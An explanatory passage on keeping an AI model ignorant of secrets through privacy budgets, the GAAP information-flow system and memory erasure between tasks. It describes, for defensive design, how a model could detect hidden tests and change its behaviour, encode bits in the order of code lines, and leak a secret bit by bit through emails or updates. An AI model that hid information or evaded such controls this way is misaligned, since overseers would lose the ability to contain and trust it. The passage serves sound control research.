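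Lahjouji and Colaco describe an "accuracy-first" approach, in which the analyst states how accurate an answer must be and the system uses the smallest privacy budget that achieves it. This could reduce waste, and it would suit debugging, where a very noisy answer can be worse than none. However, it does not by itself limit the total budget used.

Commercial pressure may also favour larger information budgets. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) argues that competition discourages developers from limiting how much value users get from a model, although such limits might be acceptable in favourable economic and political conditions. A company that restricts what its model sees might work more slowly than rivals that show their models everything.

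### A small leak does little harm

Even a tenth of a nat of information can raise the chance of guessing a yes-or-no secret from 50 to about 72 per cent. Yuan and colleagues recommend choosing the highest acceptable chance of a correct guess first, then using the guessing inequality to find the largest budget. The table shows the results for a yes-or-no secret that starts at even odds.

| Highest acceptable chance of a correct guess | Largest budget |
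|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 nats |
| 55% | 0.005 nats |
| 60% | 0.02 nats |
| 72% | 0.1 nats |
| 90% | 0.37 nats |

With 0.1 nats of information about the payment code, the model could have up to a 1.2 per cent chance of naming it, compared with one in a million at the start.

The same 0.1 nats can also leak in different ways. One gateway might give an answer that is true 72 per cent of the time, while another might reveal the truth 14 per cent of the time and otherwise give no answer. With the second, the model would guess correctly less often overall, about 57 per cent of the time, but it would sometimes be certain of the answer. If the model would cause harm only when certain, the second gateway would be more dangerous.

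A limit on ε prevents this when δ is zero. With a total ε of 0.1, a model that starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most 52.5 per cent. The answer that is true 72 per cent of the time has an ε of about 0.94.

No budget measures what a correct guess would let the model do. A 1.2 per cent chance of naming the payment code matters far less if a person must also approve each payment. A model might change its behaviour if it is 72 per cent sure whether a task is a hidden test. The company has to judge these consequences separately and set the budget accordingly.

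### What the model already knows or can infer

Even if all six premises hold, a budget limits only what the releases add to the model's knowledge. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding would have been the same without her record, so her premiums would have risen anyway. Dwork and Roth therefore do not count this as a leak of her information, even though people now know more about her health.

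That is a sensible position for medical research, because studies aim to discover such facts, and the facts may help Mary too. But a company that wants to keep a model ignorant has the same problem whether the model inferred the location of the company's database from one particular log or from general patterns in all of them.

Vadhan states the guarantee in terms of what an adversary believes after seeing a reply. Under ε-differential privacy, the probability it assigns to any event differs by at most 2ε from the probability it would have assigned after the same reply if one person's data had been left out. At ε = 0.1, that is at most 20 percentage points. The adversary may already know a great deal even without that person's data.

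The post-processing property covers whatever the model calculates from the transcript, but public documents are a separate source of information and affect the model's starting odds. A more capable model may start closer to the truth because it draws better conclusions from the same documents.

For example, suppose the ledger shows a total of ε = 2. A model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of naming a secret can reach about 7 in a million. With the same total, a model that is already 40 per cent sure of the secret from public facts can reach 83 per cent.

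Public facts can also make a harmless-looking release more revealing. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a cloud model has information that a project probably uses Django, a popular framework for building websites. The label "authentication module" then becomes more identifying, because Django projects tend to have a familiar structure. Yu and colleagues aim to limit exposure to an adversary with realistic outside knowledge, and do not claim to protect against one that knows everything.

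Models may also infer facts about their own situation. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that an AI without access to a user's history might still infer relevant facts from its environment and the user's responses elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models had begun to show reliable awareness of their circumstances in tests, and research on whether developers can prevent this was at an early stage.

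Random secrets are therefore the easiest to protect. No public document helps a model guess a randomly generated password, and the company knows exactly how likely each possible password was at the start. New, unpublished test questions are harder to protect because they may resemble older ones. The layout of a standard computer system is harder still, since a model may know most of it before the first release.

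### Forbidding a flow outright

A company could reveal nothing about a secret instead of setting a budget for it. Stanley, Verma and colleagues present GAAP, which does this for personal assistants that do tasks such as checking a user in for a flight, in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026). They assume the adversary reads everything the model receives, controls everything the model writes, and may control outside services. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by contrast, treats the model as trusted and defends against outsiders who tamper with the data it reads.

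GAAP gives the model the names of private items but not their values. The model writes a plan, such as "look up the passport number and send it to the airline", and a program on the user's side carries it out. The program labels each private value and passes the label on to anything that depends on it. Before it sends labelled data anywhere, it checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient, and prompts the user if there is no recorded decision. The model's provider counts as a recipient too, so the model can read a result only if the user has allowed the provider to receive every item on the label.

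The labels also cover indirect leaks. If the plan sends an email only when a passport number starts with 7, the email gets the passport number's label even if its text is harmless. When GAAP blocks a step, the plan continues with an error message that has the same label, so an adversary cannot use the refusal as a signal. GAAP also keeps a permanent log of what each service has received. If the airline has the passport number, GAAP treats everything the airline sends back as possibly containing it, even in a later task.

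GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in the tests, including some that succeeded against other systems, and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10 per cent. It does not protect private data that users type into their prompts, or hide the timing of those prompts.

A ban avoids several of the difficulties with budgets. It needs no noise or known probabilities, and if a thousand copies of a model each receive nothing that depends on the payment code, pooling their knowledge reveals nothing about it. But someone must identify the secret, and every route to it must pass through the program. Stanley and colleagues note that coding agents are harder to analyse than personal assistants because they write their own scripts as they work. GAAP would therefore need changes before it could protect the payroll company's systems from a model that debugs them.

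A ban's main limitation is that it cannot allow a small, measured disclosure. Suppose the model needs to know whether the payment code begins with a zero. GAAP would give the answer the same label as the code and ask the user for permission. If the user agreed and GAAP saved the decision, the same permission would later cover the whole code. The user could instead allow each disclosure "just once", but twenty such approvals could reveal the code. GAAP's log would show that the model had received something derived from the code, but not how many bits.

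A budget could fill this gap. The gateway could forbid all flows by default and count bits only for the few answers that a person has allowed. Relying instead on a checker that looks for dangerous combinations of requests would be risky. Dwork and Roth warn that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether even two queries together single out one person.

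### Erasing state between tasks

If the model's memory is erased after each task, the company can set a budget per task instead of one for the lifetime of the secret. But real tasks build on each other, so some information usually has to carry over. If the model receives n bits of notes from earlier tasks and the replies in the current task add at most b bits, the chain rule limits its information about the secret to n + b bits, regardless of how many tasks came before. With five-bit notes and one yes-or-no answer per task, the model never has more than six bits of information about the payment code. Its chance of guessing the code is at most 64 in a million, even after 10,000 tasks.

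Useful notes are much longer than five bits. If the model edits a program and reads it again in the next task, the program can store what the model has learned. The order of two lines that work either way can represent one bit, so twenty such pairs could store the whole code. AISI lists as an open problem whether theory can limit how much a model can hide in ordinary text. Until it can, the company has to count the full length of everything that passes from one task to the next, or have a trusted program rebuild it without the model's choices.

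Erasure also fails if someone outside collects the model's outputs. A model that learns one bit of the code per task could include that bit in an email or a public software update. The model would forget every bit, but anyone who knew where to look could assemble the code after twenty tasks.
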